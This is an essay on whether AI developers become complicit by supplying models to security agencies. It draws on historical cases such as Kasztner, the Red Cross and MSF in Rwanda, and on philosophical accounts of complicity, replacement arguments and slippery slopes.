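Malchiel Gruenwald, a hotelier who had lost 52 relatives at Auschwitz, made the accusation in a newsletter in 1952. Kasztner was by then an Israeli civil servant, so the government prosecuted Gruenwald for libel, but the trial came to focus on Kasztner's own conduct. In June 1955 Judge Benjamin Halevi ruled largely for Gruenwald and wrote that Kasztner had "sold his soul to the devil". Halevi believed the SS had used the train as bait. Once Kasztner accepted it, he had something to lose, and the SS could rely on his silence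 while it deported the Jews of the provinces.

Kasztner died in March 1957 after a gunman shot him, and the following year the Supreme Court overturned most of Halevi's judgment on appeal. The majority judged him by what he could reasonably have believed in 1944, which was that negotiation offered the best hope of saving the most people and that raising the alarm might wreck the talks. But all five judges upheld the finding that he had given false testimony after the war to help Kurt Becher, one of the SS officers he had dealt with.

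The charge about warnings was so serious because if one deportee in 240 had escaped on hearing the truth, that would have saved as many people as the train did. But Kasztner could not have reached all 400,000, and many would not have believed him or could not have fled because they had small children and nowhere to hide. The Supreme Court was probably right that he could not have known in 1944 which course would save more people. His testimony for Becher is harder to excuse, since by then no passengers' lives depended on it.

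### The Red Cross and its silence

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Swiss organisation that works in wars and prisons around the world, routinely bargains with repressive governments. Its delegates ask to see all the prisoners in a place of detention, speak with them without guards present, record their names and make repeat visits. In return, they normally report what they find only to the authorities in charge. Prisoners gain an outside witness, and it is harder to make them disappear once the ICRC has recorded their names. The government hears criticism that it can act on without public embarrassment. It can also publicise the visits, which may make its prisons sound better than they are.

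The ICRC publishes the conditions under which it will publicly denounce violations. The violations must be serious and repeated, and ICRC delegates must have seen them or have reliable evidence of them. Private appeals must have failed, and publicity must be in the victims' interest. In 2007 the ICRC publicly denounced Myanmar's military government, which had refused to let it visit prisoners on its usual terms. The ICRC can also take milder steps. In *Remembering the Shoah*, a speech he gave as ICRC president, Maurer (2015) listed asking other governments to intervene, suspending work under unacceptable conditions, and withdrawing where staying would do more harm than good.

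The ICRC came to this policy partly through its failure during the Holocaust. In October 1942 its leaders considered a public appeal and decided against one. By Maurer's summary, they argued that speaking out would achieve nothing, endanger the access they already had to people in need, and damage the organisation's neutrality. Delegates did visit prisoners of war in German hands, but Germany refused to let them visit the concentration camps.

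According to the ICRC's own history, it sent more than 122,000 parcels to the camps, but these did not reach the prisoners under the harshest regime and protected nobody from torture or massacre. Its delegates in Hungary witnessed the same deportations that Kasztner was trying to limit through negotiation. The ICRC did not appeal to Hungary's ruler, Miklós Horthy, until June 1944, after the Pope and President Roosevelt had intervened. The historian Gerald Steinacher, whose book the Jewish Journal reviewed, writes that this came too late for 400,000 Hungarian Jews who were already dead. Horthy halted the deportations in early July. He was under several pressures, including the course of the war, so nobody can say how much the ICRC's letter contributed, but protest was evidently less futile than the ICRC's leaders had assumed.

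The ICRC's governing assembly has since declared that the failure to protect the victims "weighs most heavily on the ICRC" (ICRC, 2006). Maurer, repeating an earlier president, called the silence a moral defeat. He thought his predecessors' central mistake was to treat Nazi Germany as an ordinary government that sometimes broke the rules. Confidential criticism can work on officials who accept the rules and want to appear to follow them, but it had little chance with a government whose purpose was to commit these crimes.

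### Doctors in the Rwandan camps

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity, faced a similar choice in 1994, and its national sections disagreed. From April to July, Hutu extremists in Rwanda organised the killing of 800,000 to one million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. When a Tutsi-led rebel army won the war, the extremists fled to Zaire and Tanzania and took hundreds of thousands of Hutu civilians with them, some by force. The extremists were the remains of a defeated government and its army rather than a state security agency, but they ran the refugee camps there much as one would.

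Aid workers unintentionally helped them do so. Binet (2026) recounts in *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995* that the agencies laid out the camps along the lines of Rwanda's old administration, which left the old leaders in charge. Those leaders drew up the lists of people entitled to food, inflated the numbers and took much of what arrived. The UN refugee agency employed local mayors as assistants at $24 a month, although survivors had accused some of them of taking part in the killing. An MSF administrator remembered shaking hands with one such mayor before he understood who the man was.

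MSF found the fraud through its own medical work. In June the leaders' lists put the population of Benaco, a camp in Tanzania, at 340,000, and the UN, the food agencies and the press all used that figure. MSF had vaccinated the camp's children against measles and surveyed their nutrition, and those counts showed that the lists were greatly exaggerated.

The leaders also used violence to stop people going home. In August, militiamen attacked 200 refugees preparing to return to Rwanda, and two days later the UN refugee agency said the camps in Zaire were in a "virtual state of war", according to a companion chronology, MSF's *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995* (2025). In November, the charities working in Zaire asked the UN Security Council for an international police force to separate the killers from the other refugees, but the Council did not provide one.

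The French section then pulled out of Zaire in November and Tanzania in December, and explained its decision publicly. According to Binet, it held that a humanitarian organisation has no mandate except the one it gives itself, so it was free to refuse, and that its aid was strengthening the killers and making them look legitimate. It left only after the medical emergency had passed. Its coordinator in Tanzania told reporters that 2 to 4 per cent of the refugees were malnourished, compared with about 7 per cent of local Tanzanians (*Charity Quits Camps*, The Moscow Times). Those figures support leaving less than they seem to, because the refugees were well fed partly thanks to the aid.

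The Belgian, Dutch and Spanish sections stayed. They argued that the refugees still needed care and that nobody had yet tried everything to break the leaders' control. The Belgians tried to reduce the leaders' control over supplies, which they called "humanitarian resistance", and the Dutch collected evidence to press foreign governments to act. Neither approach worked well enough. In July 1995 the Belgian and Dutch sections decided to end their programmes because the situation had not improved, and they had left by the end of the year.

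That result favours the French view of what staying could change, though the sections that stayed also treated patients for another year. Because those sections stayed, the French departure was a poor test of how much harm refusal does. Refugees could still find a doctor, and food, which came mainly from the UN's World Food Programme, kept arriving. The French could avoid complicity with less harm to the refugees than if every section had left together.

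### Comparing the bargains

| Case | Could outsiders check the benefit? | Could the negotiator leave? | Did those affected know? | What did the other side gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolpe | Hardly | Yes, but the dissidents could not | They knew that he dealt with the state, but not what he told the Stasi | Insight into the church, and possibly reports on individuals |
| Prisoner purchase | Yes, by counting arrivals | Yes | Often only on the day of release | Money, and fewer opponents at home |
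| Kasztner | Yes for the train, no for the missing warnings | Only by abandoning the passengers | Most of the deportees did not | A ransom, and perhaps quieter deportations |
| Red Cross visits | Partly, through repeat visits | Yes | Prisoners meet the delegates, and the general terms are public | Private advice and some respectability |
| MSF | Yes, through health surveys | Yes | Refugees could see who controlled the food | Food, legitimacy and a hold over the refugees |

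A count of the people saved is not enough to judge these negotiations. Kasztner has the most exact count of all the negotiators, yet he faced the worst accusations, because the dispute was about people who were not on the train. The measles campaign in Benaco was more useful to MSF's decision because it showed staff how much the other side was taking. In the AI case, Anthropic can report how well its nuclear classifier performs, but nobody outside the government can say how many flaws found by Mythos the NSA keeps for its own use.

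Negotiators' ability to walk away protected them only while they were willing to do it. Halevi's point about Kasztner's train also applies to the ICRC's visits to prisoners of war. Both were real benefits that gave the negotiators a reason to keep quiet about something worse. That reason grows stronger as the relationship does more good. A developer that gets valuable warnings about foreign hackers from the NSA will find it harder to complain about how the agency uses its models.

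The cases differed in whether the rules governing confidentiality were public. A prisoner who talks to a Red Cross delegate knows roughly what the delegate will do with the information, and anyone can read when the organisation may go public. Stolpe's church members had no such rules to consult. The American early-access framework is closer to Stolpe's arrangement in this respect, because the government has withheld both the rules and the test results.

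The bargains differed most in what the other side gained. Confidential reports give a prison governor little he could use against his prisoners. Food in the Rwandan camps was the most self-defeating bargain, because it gave armed men power over the refugees it was meant to feed. The prisoner purchase falls in between, because money can pay for hospitals or for more secret policemen.

These cases can't show how often such bargains succeed. People remember them because they ended in trials or bitter quarrels, while a private appeal that freed one prisoner may have left no record.

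### Where the analogy fails

An AI developer that agrees to operational use supplies a capability, whereas Stolpe, Kasztner and the Red Cross gave the other side information, money or respectability. The Stasi could already open letters and the SS could already run trains, but a model like Mythos can find thousands of weaknesses that an agency's own staff would have missed. Food aid is the closest of the older cases, but the French section's doctors could leave, and the food they had helped to justify would soon run out. An agency with a copy of a model on its own network can keep using it after the developer has changed its mind.

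This difference counts only against some forms of engagement, because others resemble a Red Cross visit more than a shipment of food. Anthropic's nuclear classifier needed only a list from the agency, and a developer that reports an incident shares facts about a failure, not the model itself.

Agencies also often pay developers, which gives developers a reason to overrate the good they do. Kasztner's judges could argue about whether he favoured his relatives, but he was not selling anything to the SS. Payment doesn't prove bad faith, and the ICRC gets most of its money from governments. But those governments are not buying a service for their own prisons, while an agency that pays for a model is a customer the developer would like to keep. Outsiders therefore have more reason to ask for evidence when a developer says its contract protects the public than they would with an unpaid negotiator.

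Developers are in one way much better placed than Kasztner and Stolpe were. The SS and the Stasi held the people the two men were trying to save, so refusing to deal meant leaving those people to their captors. The danger to a hospital's patients comes mainly from criminals and foreign states, not the NSA. A developer that turns the agency down can still repair software, warn the hospital directly or work with a civil testing body, while Kasztner had no other office to approach. Developers therefore cannot plead necessity as easily, and they have more freedom to accept one form of engagement and decline another.

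Most of the people at risk also cannot be identified. Kasztner had a passenger list, and West Germany knew whom it was paying for. But if a developer and an agency repair a hospital's software before it is hacked, neither the developer nor the patients will know that the repair prevented an attack. A foreign dissident may likewise never learn that the agency used the same model to break into their phone. Because both the good and the harm are hard to trace to individuals, a developer that wants to know whether its bargain is working has to rely on totals, such as how many flaws the agency passed on for repair and how many it kept. The agency holds those totals, and it has every reason to publish the number of flaws it passed on and classify the number it kept.

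## When does engagement make a developer complicit, and can refusal do so too?

A developer that supplies a model to a security agency may share the blame for a wrong the agency commits with it, even if the developer never learns of that wrong. Complicity is a blameworthy contribution to a wrong committed by someone else, the principal wrongdoer. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, a short account of their book on the subject, distinguish complicity from two other kinds of involvement. People who commit a wrong together, like a gang robbing a bank, are all principals, and each is fully responsible. People whose involvement has no causal effect, such as someone who forgives a crime long past, contribute nothing and so are not complicit, though they may deserve criticism for something else.

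Most dealings between a developer and an agency fall between these two. Anthropic does not choose the NSA's targets, but NSA staff used Mythos to look for weaknesses in foreign networks. Philosophers disagree about what makes a supplier in this position blameworthy, especially when the supplier can say that the agency would have done the same work without its help.

### Contributions that change nothing

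In February 1945, hundreds of British and American bombers set fire to Dresden and killed about 25,000 people. The city would have burned just the same without any one of the crews. Kutz (2010), in *Complicitous Accountability*, nevertheless holds every airman accountable for the whole raid.

The blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* describes two common assumptions that Kutz rejects: that people are accountable only for harms to which they made a difference, and only for harms they could control. In a passage that Soyo_Kim (2025) reproduces in *Kutz (2000) Complicity (4) Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, Kutz explains that under these assumptions, if no individual made a difference, no individual is accountable, and since groups consist of individuals, nobody is accountable for what they did together. He instead bases accountability on what he calls a participatory intention.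 Each airman meant to do his part in the raid, so each is accountable for the raid, however little his own bombs added.

Kutz's principle clearly covers a developer whose engineers help an agency plan and run an operation. It applies less clearly to a developer that sells a general-purpose model and prefers not to know how the agency uses it, because that developer intends to take part in a sale, not in spying. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would widen the principle from intentional to knowing participation, which would cover this seller once it learned how the agency used the model. But knowing participation covers a lot of people. The company that sells the NSA its electricity knows who the customer is and roughly what the customer does, yet hardly anyone would call the company complicit in a particular break-in. The principle therefore also seems to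 need some measure of the participant's contribution.

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, thinks an accomplice always makes a difference through the principal wrongdoer. Someone who pays a hitman causes a killing, although only the hitman is a killer. A harder case is a man who lends tools to a burglar who would have got into the house anyway. Gardner holds him complicit as long as the tools helped. If they did not, the man tried to assist a burglary and failed, which may be wrong but is not complicity. Gardner reasons that the lender added a burglary he contributed to and removed one he would have had no part in. The second doesn't offset the first, because he is answerable only for the burglary he contributed to. A sceptic may feel that this stretches the word "difference" and leaves Gardner close to Kutz, since both blame a helper who left the world no worse.

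Philosophers still disagree about helpers whose help went unused. Suppose an agency licenses models from three developers for an operation against foreign journalists, and all three know about the operation and agree to play a part. The agency uses only one of the models. Kutz would hold all three developers accountable. Gardner would call only the developer whose model was used complicit and say that the other two had tried to be. Lepora and Goodin also count potential contributions, such as that of a back-up assassin who never has to fire. Their answer is the most useful to a developer deciding whether to take part, because the developer cannot know in advance whose model the agency will use.

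Very small contributions raise a similar difficulty. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred villagers, each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. A hundred bandits each steal one bowl. By the next week they have developed scruples, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again. A developer whose model supplies a hundredth of an agency's leads is in the same position as each bandit in the second week. It should count its share of the total harm instead of asking whether any one victim would have noticed if it had not contributed.

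### Grading the blame

Complicity comes in degrees, which the word itself tends to hide. In Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), blame depends on how bad the principal's wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for contributing, how much the contribution helps, and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purposes. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, prints the formula in symbols:

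`CB = (RF*BF*CF) + (RF*SP)`

CB is the blameworthiness of the complicit act. BF is the badness of the wrong, RF is the contributor's responsibility, CF is the size of the contribution, and SP is the shared purpose.

Responsibility (RF) depends on whether the contributor acted voluntarily, knew that the act would contribute, and knew that what it contributed to was wrong. If any of these is wholly missing, RF is zero, and the blame is zero too, because RF appears in both halves of the formula. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but deserves no blame. For Lepora and Goodin, knowledge includes what a person could and should have found out, so a developer can't reduce its blame by telling its staff not to ask.

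The size of a contribution to a wrong depends partly on whether the wrong could have happened without it. It also depends on how causally close the contribution is to the wrong, whether the contributor can reverse it, when it came, and whether the contributor helped make the plan or merely went along with it. Writing the particular program that opens a journalist's phone is much closer to a break-in than training a general model is.

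A person can be complicit in a wrong without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, although sharing it makes the complicity worse. Soyo_Kim (2025), in *Lepora and Goodin (2013). On Complicity and Compromise (5) Responsibility for Complicity*, reproduces Lepora and Goodin's example of a doctor who prescribes pills to a woman for a very large fee, knowing that she wants to drug her husband so that she can see her lover. The doctor doesn't care about the affair and would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to pay again. He shares no purpose with her, but she could not have drugged her husband without him. A developer whose only interest in a surveillance programme is the payment is in much the same position.

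Lepora and Goodin also tie the contributor's blame to how bad the wrong is, not to how blameworthy the principal is. In one of their cases, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam deserves more of the blame because Jim acted under duress. In intelligence work, an analyst who targets an innocent person after honestly misreading the evidence may deserve little blame, while a developer that knew its model often invented such evidence but said nothing would deserve a good deal.

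### Sharing the aim, and having influence

Catholic moral theologians have worked on the same problem for centuries. Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century Italian theologian, gave the usual account of their main distinction, which is between formal and material cooperation. In formal cooperation, the helper shares the wrongdoer's intention, and no benefit can justify it. In material cooperation, the helper contributes without sharing that intention. This may be permissible if the helper's own act is not wrong in itself and there is a good enough reason for it. The reason must be stronger if the wrong is graver, the help is more closely connected to it, or the wrongdoer would find it harder to manage without the help.

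Selling an agency a model for defence, while knowing that some of its staff will use it to attack, would normally be material cooperation. One test is whether the developer would be disappointed if the attacks stopped. A developer that advertised its model's skill at breaking into foreign phones, or took a fee for each successful break-in, would have a stake in the wrong and would come close to formal cooperation, whatever its contract said. The theologians rule out formal cooperation, whereas Lepora and Goodin hold that a shared purpose adds to the blame but does not automatically rule an act out. The theologians' distinction is hard to apply to a company, because its safety staff may dislike the use its sales staff promote.

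The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, describe three ways a company can be involved in a harm, each with different duties. A company that causes a harm should stop. One that contributes to a harm should end its contribution and use its leverage, meaning its power to change what others do, to reduce any harm that remains. In both cases, the company should also help remedy the damage. A company may instead be linked to a harm only through a customer who uses its product. It then has no duty to remedy the damage, but it should still use its leverage, and consider ending the relationship if it has no leverage and can't gain any.

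A developer whose customer secretly breaks the contract would probably be linked to the harm, but if it learned of the breach and renewed the contract unchanged, it would be hard to say that it was only linked. The UN's human rights office gave similar advice about banks in 2017, saying that a bank can move from being linked to a harm to contributing to it if it leaves a known problem alone. Under the Principles, a company should also consider whether leaving would itself damage human rights. The Principles are not binding law and are vague about how much leverage is enough, but they draw attention to what a supplier does after it learns of a problem, which the philosophers mostly treat as a detail.

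### "If we don't, someone worse will"

Bernard Williams introduced the standard case for testing the replacement argument in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague offers him a post in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. When George says he objects to such weapons, the colleague answers that the work will go ahead anyway, and that if George declines, the post will go to a man with no scruples who will do the research faster. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the job. If only the results matter, George should take it, since his family will be better off and the weapons will be developed more slowly.

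A developer has to check whether that reasoning fits the facts before deciding whether it is sound. Williams stipulated that the rival exists and is keener. In practice, a rival may need time to replace a leading model, and the replacement may be worse. In an illustrative case, an agency with a two-year contract would misuse a developer's model once a month, or 24 times in all. If the developer refuses, a rival takes over after four months with a model that is 80 per cent as useful, and the agency misuses that one 16 times (20 months at 0.8 a month). Refusal prevents eight misuses in this case, so it is false that refusing would change nothing.

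Suppose the first developer has use restrictions and the rival has none. If the restrictions stop half of the misuses, accepting the contract leads to 12 misuses and refusing leads to 16. With these numbers, accepting is the better choice only if the restrictions stop more than a third of the misuses. The replacement argument therefore depends on how many misuses the restrictions stop, which the developer often can't check because the agency runs the model on a classified network. The delay caused by refusing would also deprive the public of some of the model's defensive benefits, which counts in favour of accepting.

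Gardner thinks motive matters too. He considers an arms dealer who says that if he doesn't sell the weapons, somebody else will. The dealer may be right, but a person can justify a wrong by pointing to worse wrongs he prevented only if he acted in order to prevent them, and the dealer acted to make money. Likewise, a developer that took a contract for the revenue can't later justify it by saying that a careless rival would have taken it instead. If it really took the contract to keep the rival out, it should be willing to give up the work to somebody more careful, and to leave if its restrictions turn out not to work. The dealer's motive is also some guide to what he will do next, when profit and restraint conflict. That is the reply to someone who cares only about outcomes and finds Gardner's view odd because the victims are just as well off whatever the dealer was thinking.

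Williams's own, more basic objection was that each person is specially responsible for what he himself does. He argued that a theory that requires George to drop his deepest commitments whenever a rival's plans change which choice has the best results treats him as a mere means of producing those results, and makes his integrity meaningless. Williams still accepted that results can matter, and in a companion case he thought a man should probably shoot one prisoner to save nineteen.

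Glover was not persuaded. If George's refusal does speed up the weapons' development, then George is putting his own moral record ahead of the lives of the people the weapons kill. But Glover did not think the replacement argument succeeds as often as people use it, because they tend to leave out side effects, such as the encouragement others take from seeing a respectable person accept the job.

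Glover seems right about what matters most when the danger to other people is grave and the facts are clear. But the facts are rarely clear, and side effects are large in an industry where a few leading companies watch one another. The integrity objection also applies better to an employee than to a company. An engineer who has spent years opposing surveillance can reasonably refuse to build it, even if a colleague will. A company has no conscience of its own to protect, but it has staff who joined because of its promises, and some may leave if it breaks them.

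### The price of clean hands

Refusal can harm people whom the developer is best placed to protect. If Anthropic had refused to deal with any state security agency, its staff would have avoided all association with a nuclear weapons body, but its nuclear classifier would have been worse at catching someone trying to build a bomb, and it is hard to see whom the refusal would have protected.

Gardner gives a more general reason for taking such losses seriously. He thinks preventing wrongs is everybody's concern, whoever commits them. In his example, kidnappers tell a man to torture one innocent person to death, or else they will torture a hundred. On this view, the man is being squeamish if he refuses because he cares more about his own wrongs than about other people's. But Gardner adds that people can usually prevent their own wrongs more easily than other people's, so it often makes sense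 to look after their own conduct first. A developer can decide what it sells, but it has much less power over what criminals or foreign governments do.

In *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973), Michael Walzer described a politician who must decide whether to order the torture of a captured rebel. The rebel probably knows where his group has hidden bombs that will go off in apartment buildings within the next day. The politician believes torture is wrong but orders it to save the people in the buildings. Walzer thought he might be right to do so but would still be guilty of a wrong. The guilt shows that he took the moral rule seriously. Walzer also wanted some kind of public penalty, though he could not say who would impose it.

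*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* reports that Lepora and Goodin would rather admit that a lesser evil is an evil than deny it because the contributor meant well. In their chapter on the Rwandan refugee camps, they say that contributing to a wrong can be the right thing to do on balance. A developer that accepted this view would say publicly what it had contributed to and why, and help to repair the damage. Companies more often say they take the concerns seriously and comply with the law.

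Walzer's idea of dirty hands fits a developer less well than it fits a politician. Voters chose the politician to act for them in emergencies and can remove him, whereas the developer is unelected and usually makes money from the arrangement. But a developer that refuses also sets its own judgement above that of an elected government, and people who dislike unaccountable companies have reason to dislike that too. The developer's lack of a mandate doesn't settle whether it should help or refuse, but it weakens any claim that it had to do something terrible for the public's sake. If the emergency is real, an elected government can take responsibility openly by passing a law that compels the help.

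### When a failure to help counts as complicity

Refusing to engage can make a developer complicit in attacks it might have prevented, as defenders of engagement sometimes say, but the fault is usually a different one.

Complicity requires a wrong committed by someone else. If a developer's own faulty model shuts down a hospital's computers, nobody else has committed a wrong, so the developer is directly responsible for the damage. Gardner gives the example of a parent who leaves a toddler alone for a month without food. That parent kills the child, whereas a parent who fails to stop somebody else from poisoning the child is at most an accomplice.

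Where there is a principal wrongdoer, the accounts differ on when inaction makes a person complicit. Gardner allows that failing to prevent a wrong can be enough, if the person was well placed to prevent it. Lepora and Goodin require the inaction to have had at least a potential effect on the wrongdoer. Suppose criminals learn that a developer never reports attacks planned using its service, and so plan more of them. The developer's silence has then helped them, and it counts as complicity on either account. Rezső Kasztner faced this kind of accusation, because his accusers believed that the SS had relied on his silence to keep the deportations orderly.

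Suppose a developer declines to give the NSA a model for defensive work, and a year later a criminal gang uses a different company's model to lock a hospital's records. The gang did not rely on the refusal and probably never heard of it. With the model, the NSA might have found the flaw the gang exploited in time, or it might not have looked. The developer may have failed to give help it could easily have given, which is a fault if it had no good reason, but calling it complicit in the gang's crime would blur the difference between a bystander and a helper. The charge would be fairer if the developer already knew of the flaw and withheld the information, since warning the hospital would have taken almost no effort.

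Balzacq and Rousseau (2020) go further in *Blame and Complicity in International Relations*. They argue that governments that condemn atrocities abroad and then do nothing are often protecting themselves against a later charge of complicity, and that the condemnation makes it easier for them to stay out. They propose that blaming somebody commits the speaker to some action, and that a state that ignores this commitment becomes complicit. That seems to stretch the word, because a government whose statement had no effect on the killers is hypocritical but has not helped them. Still, the point about commitment applies to a developer that denounces an agency's surveillance as a threat to the public and cites it as a reason not to cooperate. If the developer believes what it says, it should put some effort into protecting the public in other ways.

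The last and weakest version of the charge is that a developer that refuses becomes complicit in the agency's own abuses, because it could have moderated them from the inside. The developer has contributed nothing to those abuses, and courts and legislators are far better placed than a supplier to restrain an agency.

### One model, two uses

An example shows how the factors work together. A signals intelligence agency asks a developer for a model to test the defences of its own country's military networks, and the contract limits the model to that purpose. The agency's staff also use it to find weaknesses in foreign phones, which they exploit to read the messages of journalists who have done nothing more than report on the government. The wrong is serious but much less bad than murder, so let its badness be 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

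Every number in the table is illustrative. The blame in the last column comes from the formula that *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives.

| The developer's situation | Responsibility (RF) | Contribution (CF) | Shared purpose (SP) | Blame (CB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency deceives it, and it could not have found out | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| It has good reason to suspect but doesn't ask | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 |
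| It knows, could cut off access, and carries on | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 |
| It knows beforehand and hands over a copy it can't recall | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.48 |
| It knows, could cut off access, and wants the spying to succeed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 |

The developer's knowledge affects the verdict more than any other factor. Across the first three rows, the model gives the agency the same help, but the developer's blame rises from zero to 0.30. A developer can rarely stay in the first row for long. Once newspapers had reported the NSA's experiment with Mythos, any developer supplying a similar model to a similar agency could foresee similar use. That is reason enough to ask how the agency will use the model, even though foreseeing work against foreign militaries is different from knowing about spying on journalists.

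The last row shows the effect of purpose, but also a weakness in the formula, whose second half, RF*SP, omits the badness of the wrong. A developer that shared the purpose of a trivial wrong, with a badness of 0.01, would still get a blame of just over 0.5, which is absurd. The problem disappears at a badness of zero, because nobody can know that an innocent act is wrong, so responsibility is also zero. The result also depends on how much weight the scale gives to shared purpose. If the maximum were 0.3 instead of 1, and the developer scored half the maximum, the last row would come to 0.45 and fall below the row above. The formula is better at showing which facts matter than at ranking close cases.

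Being able to switch a model off reduces a developer's blame only if the developer is prepared to do so. A developer that runs the model on its own computers contributes less at first than one that hands over a copy, but it voluntarily contributes again every month that it knows about the spying and leaves the access open. If a developer that handed over a copy was honestly deceived, and ends its updates and support when it finds out, it isn't choosing to contribute to what the agency does afterwards.

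Legal compulsion would lower the developer's responsibility in any row. If a court order left the developer in the third row with a fifth of its freedom to refuse, its responsibility would fall to 0.2 and its blame to 0.06.

The other accounts lead to similar verdicts on the third row, for different reasons. Kutz would ask whether the developer meant to take part in the spying, and might let it off if it had joined only in the defensive tests, though Lawson's wider principle would not. Gardner would find that the developer had contributed and ask for its reasons. A Catholic theologian would call it material cooperation and ask whether the defensive work was important enough to excuse it, and whether the agency could have had that work without the spying. Under the UN Principles, the developer should already have been using its leverage.

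If the targets had been the command network of an army preparing to invade a neighbour, many people would set the badness close to zero, which would remove most of the complicity. The formula also measures only *pro tanto* blame, meaning blame for the contribution before weighing any good that came with it. If the defensive tests protect thousands of soldiers and the developer has no other way to provide them, it might still be right to continue for a while, as long as it is pressing the agency to stop spying on the journalists. It would not have that excuse if it could run the same tests on its own computers, with the agency's staff sending it the software to examine.

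## Does a first concession lead to worse ones, and does refusal have a slope of its own?

A developer that agrees to help an agency defend military networks has to think about what the agency will ask for next. Critics of engagement predict that the developer will accept one request after another until it is helping with spying or targeting that it would have refused at the start. Defenders of engagement predict that a developer that refuses will lose its influence, that a less careful company will take its place, and that the government will eventually compel the work. Both sides are making slippery-slope arguments, in which someone objects to an acceptable first step because it makes a later, unacceptable one more likely.

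### What the argument has to prove

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision you may like materially raises the chance that other people will make a decision you oppose. The second decision doesn't have to follow logically from the first. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (Rizzo and Whitman 2003) adds that the second decision doesn't have to become highly likely, let alone inevitable.

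The words "other people" matter because the executives who sign a first contract may be sure that they would stop at defence, but their successors, investors and competitors will make many of the later decisions, and so will the agency. Volokh therefore asks whether those people are likely to respect a line, even if someone can draw one.

In *Which slopes are slippery?*, Bernard Williams (1995) separated objections to where a slope ends from objections that any stopping place on it would be arbitrary. The second kind of objection proves little, because people can keep to an arbitrary limit. The survey *Slippery Slope Arguments* gives the example of a 30 mph speed limit, which drivers can obey even though 28 or 32 might save as many lives. Williams called a line reasonable if there is a decent argument for it, and effective if people will actually keep to it. A line can be reasonable without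 being effective, but it has to be effective to be a stable stopping point.

*A Misconception About Slippery Slope Arguments* quotes the legal scholar Rick Hills, who replies to such arguments that there is usually a "conceptual ledge", a natural place to stop for anybody who looks for one. There is a fairly clear ledge between testing a model and using it for missions. But the NSA's experiment with Mythos seems to have moved from testing to missions without anybody announcing it, so the ledge may be easy to miss in practice.

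People can also lose sight of where they started. Williams borrowed an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman about Han van Meegeren, who forged Vermeers. Experts accepted his forgeries even as they got worse, because the "Vermeers" they compared each new one with included his earlier fakes. When they compared the latest only with real Vermeers, they could see how bad it was. A developer makes the same mistake if it compares each agency request with last year's contract instead of with the policy it had before its first contract.

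### How one step makes the next easier

Volokh's main example is gun registration, which some gun owners fear will lead to confiscation. He doubts that it would do so by making people see gun ownership as a privilege, or by putting off so many buyers that gun owners have fewer votes. He takes more seriously the possibility that registration would make confiscation easier by giving the police a list of houses to search. Anyone making a slippery-slope argument should be able to explain how the first step would lead to the second. At least four of the mechanisms Volokh describes could apply to AI developers.

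Putting a model on a classified network requires security approvals, special machines and staff with clearances. Once a developer has paid for these, adding another mission costs little.

**Changed attitudes.** People tend to assume that an existing rule has good reasons behind it, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. Volokh, in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, adds that the effect depends on what people think those reasons are. If a developer tells its staff that it took a contract to protect hospitals, that reason doesn't justify helping the agency with targeting later. If it tells them that elected governments should decide how to use its models, they could use the same reason to justify almost any later request.

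Employees may tolerate a series of small changes because no single one seems worth a fight, and anyone who objects to a reworded clause looks petty.

The first decision can shift power by changing who takes part in the next one. Volokh's *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* gives the example of a law that lets noncitizen immigrants vote, after which they may vote for more immigration. In a company, the staff who object most to military work may resign over the first contract, while managers hire people to work on it.

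A compromise can also be unstable because the customer likes it least. An army might prefer a model with no restrictions, but rather have no model than one that could refuse an order in combat. A developer that offered the restricted model would come under pressure to concede more or withdraw. The White House memorandum of June 2026 suggests that the US government has roughly these preferences, since it directs agencies to ensure that no supplier can block their use of a system.

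None of these mechanisms is inevitable, and Volokh accepts that a first step sometimes makes the second less likely. He also warns that opponents of a first step tend to overlook a drawback of blocking it. Fear of what comes later can stop people from doing something useful, such as building a nuclear classifier with a weapons agency, even when most of them agree it is useful. He suggests looking for ways to make the later step less likely, so that people can agree on the first.

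### What the experiments found

*The Slippery Slope Argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) tested whether people judge these arguments sensibly. Sixty students at Cardiff University read short arguments on four subjects, including identity cards and voluntary euthanasia, that varied in how likely the feared outcome seemed and how bad it was. On a scale from 0 to 10, the students rated the arguments most convincing when the outcome was both likely and very bad, and least convincing when it was neither. This matches decision theory, in which the weight of a risk depends on both its likelihood and its severity, so people are not simply falling for a fallacy.

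A second experiment examined how slippage might happen. Sixty students read about an invented dispute in Finland over which areas deserved protection as places of natural beauty, based on how many large animal species lived there. Areas with 224 and 259 species had qualified, and areas with 114 and 149 had not. Some students also learned that an area with 194 species had qualified, and others that an area with 218 had. They then decided whether an area with 179 should qualify.

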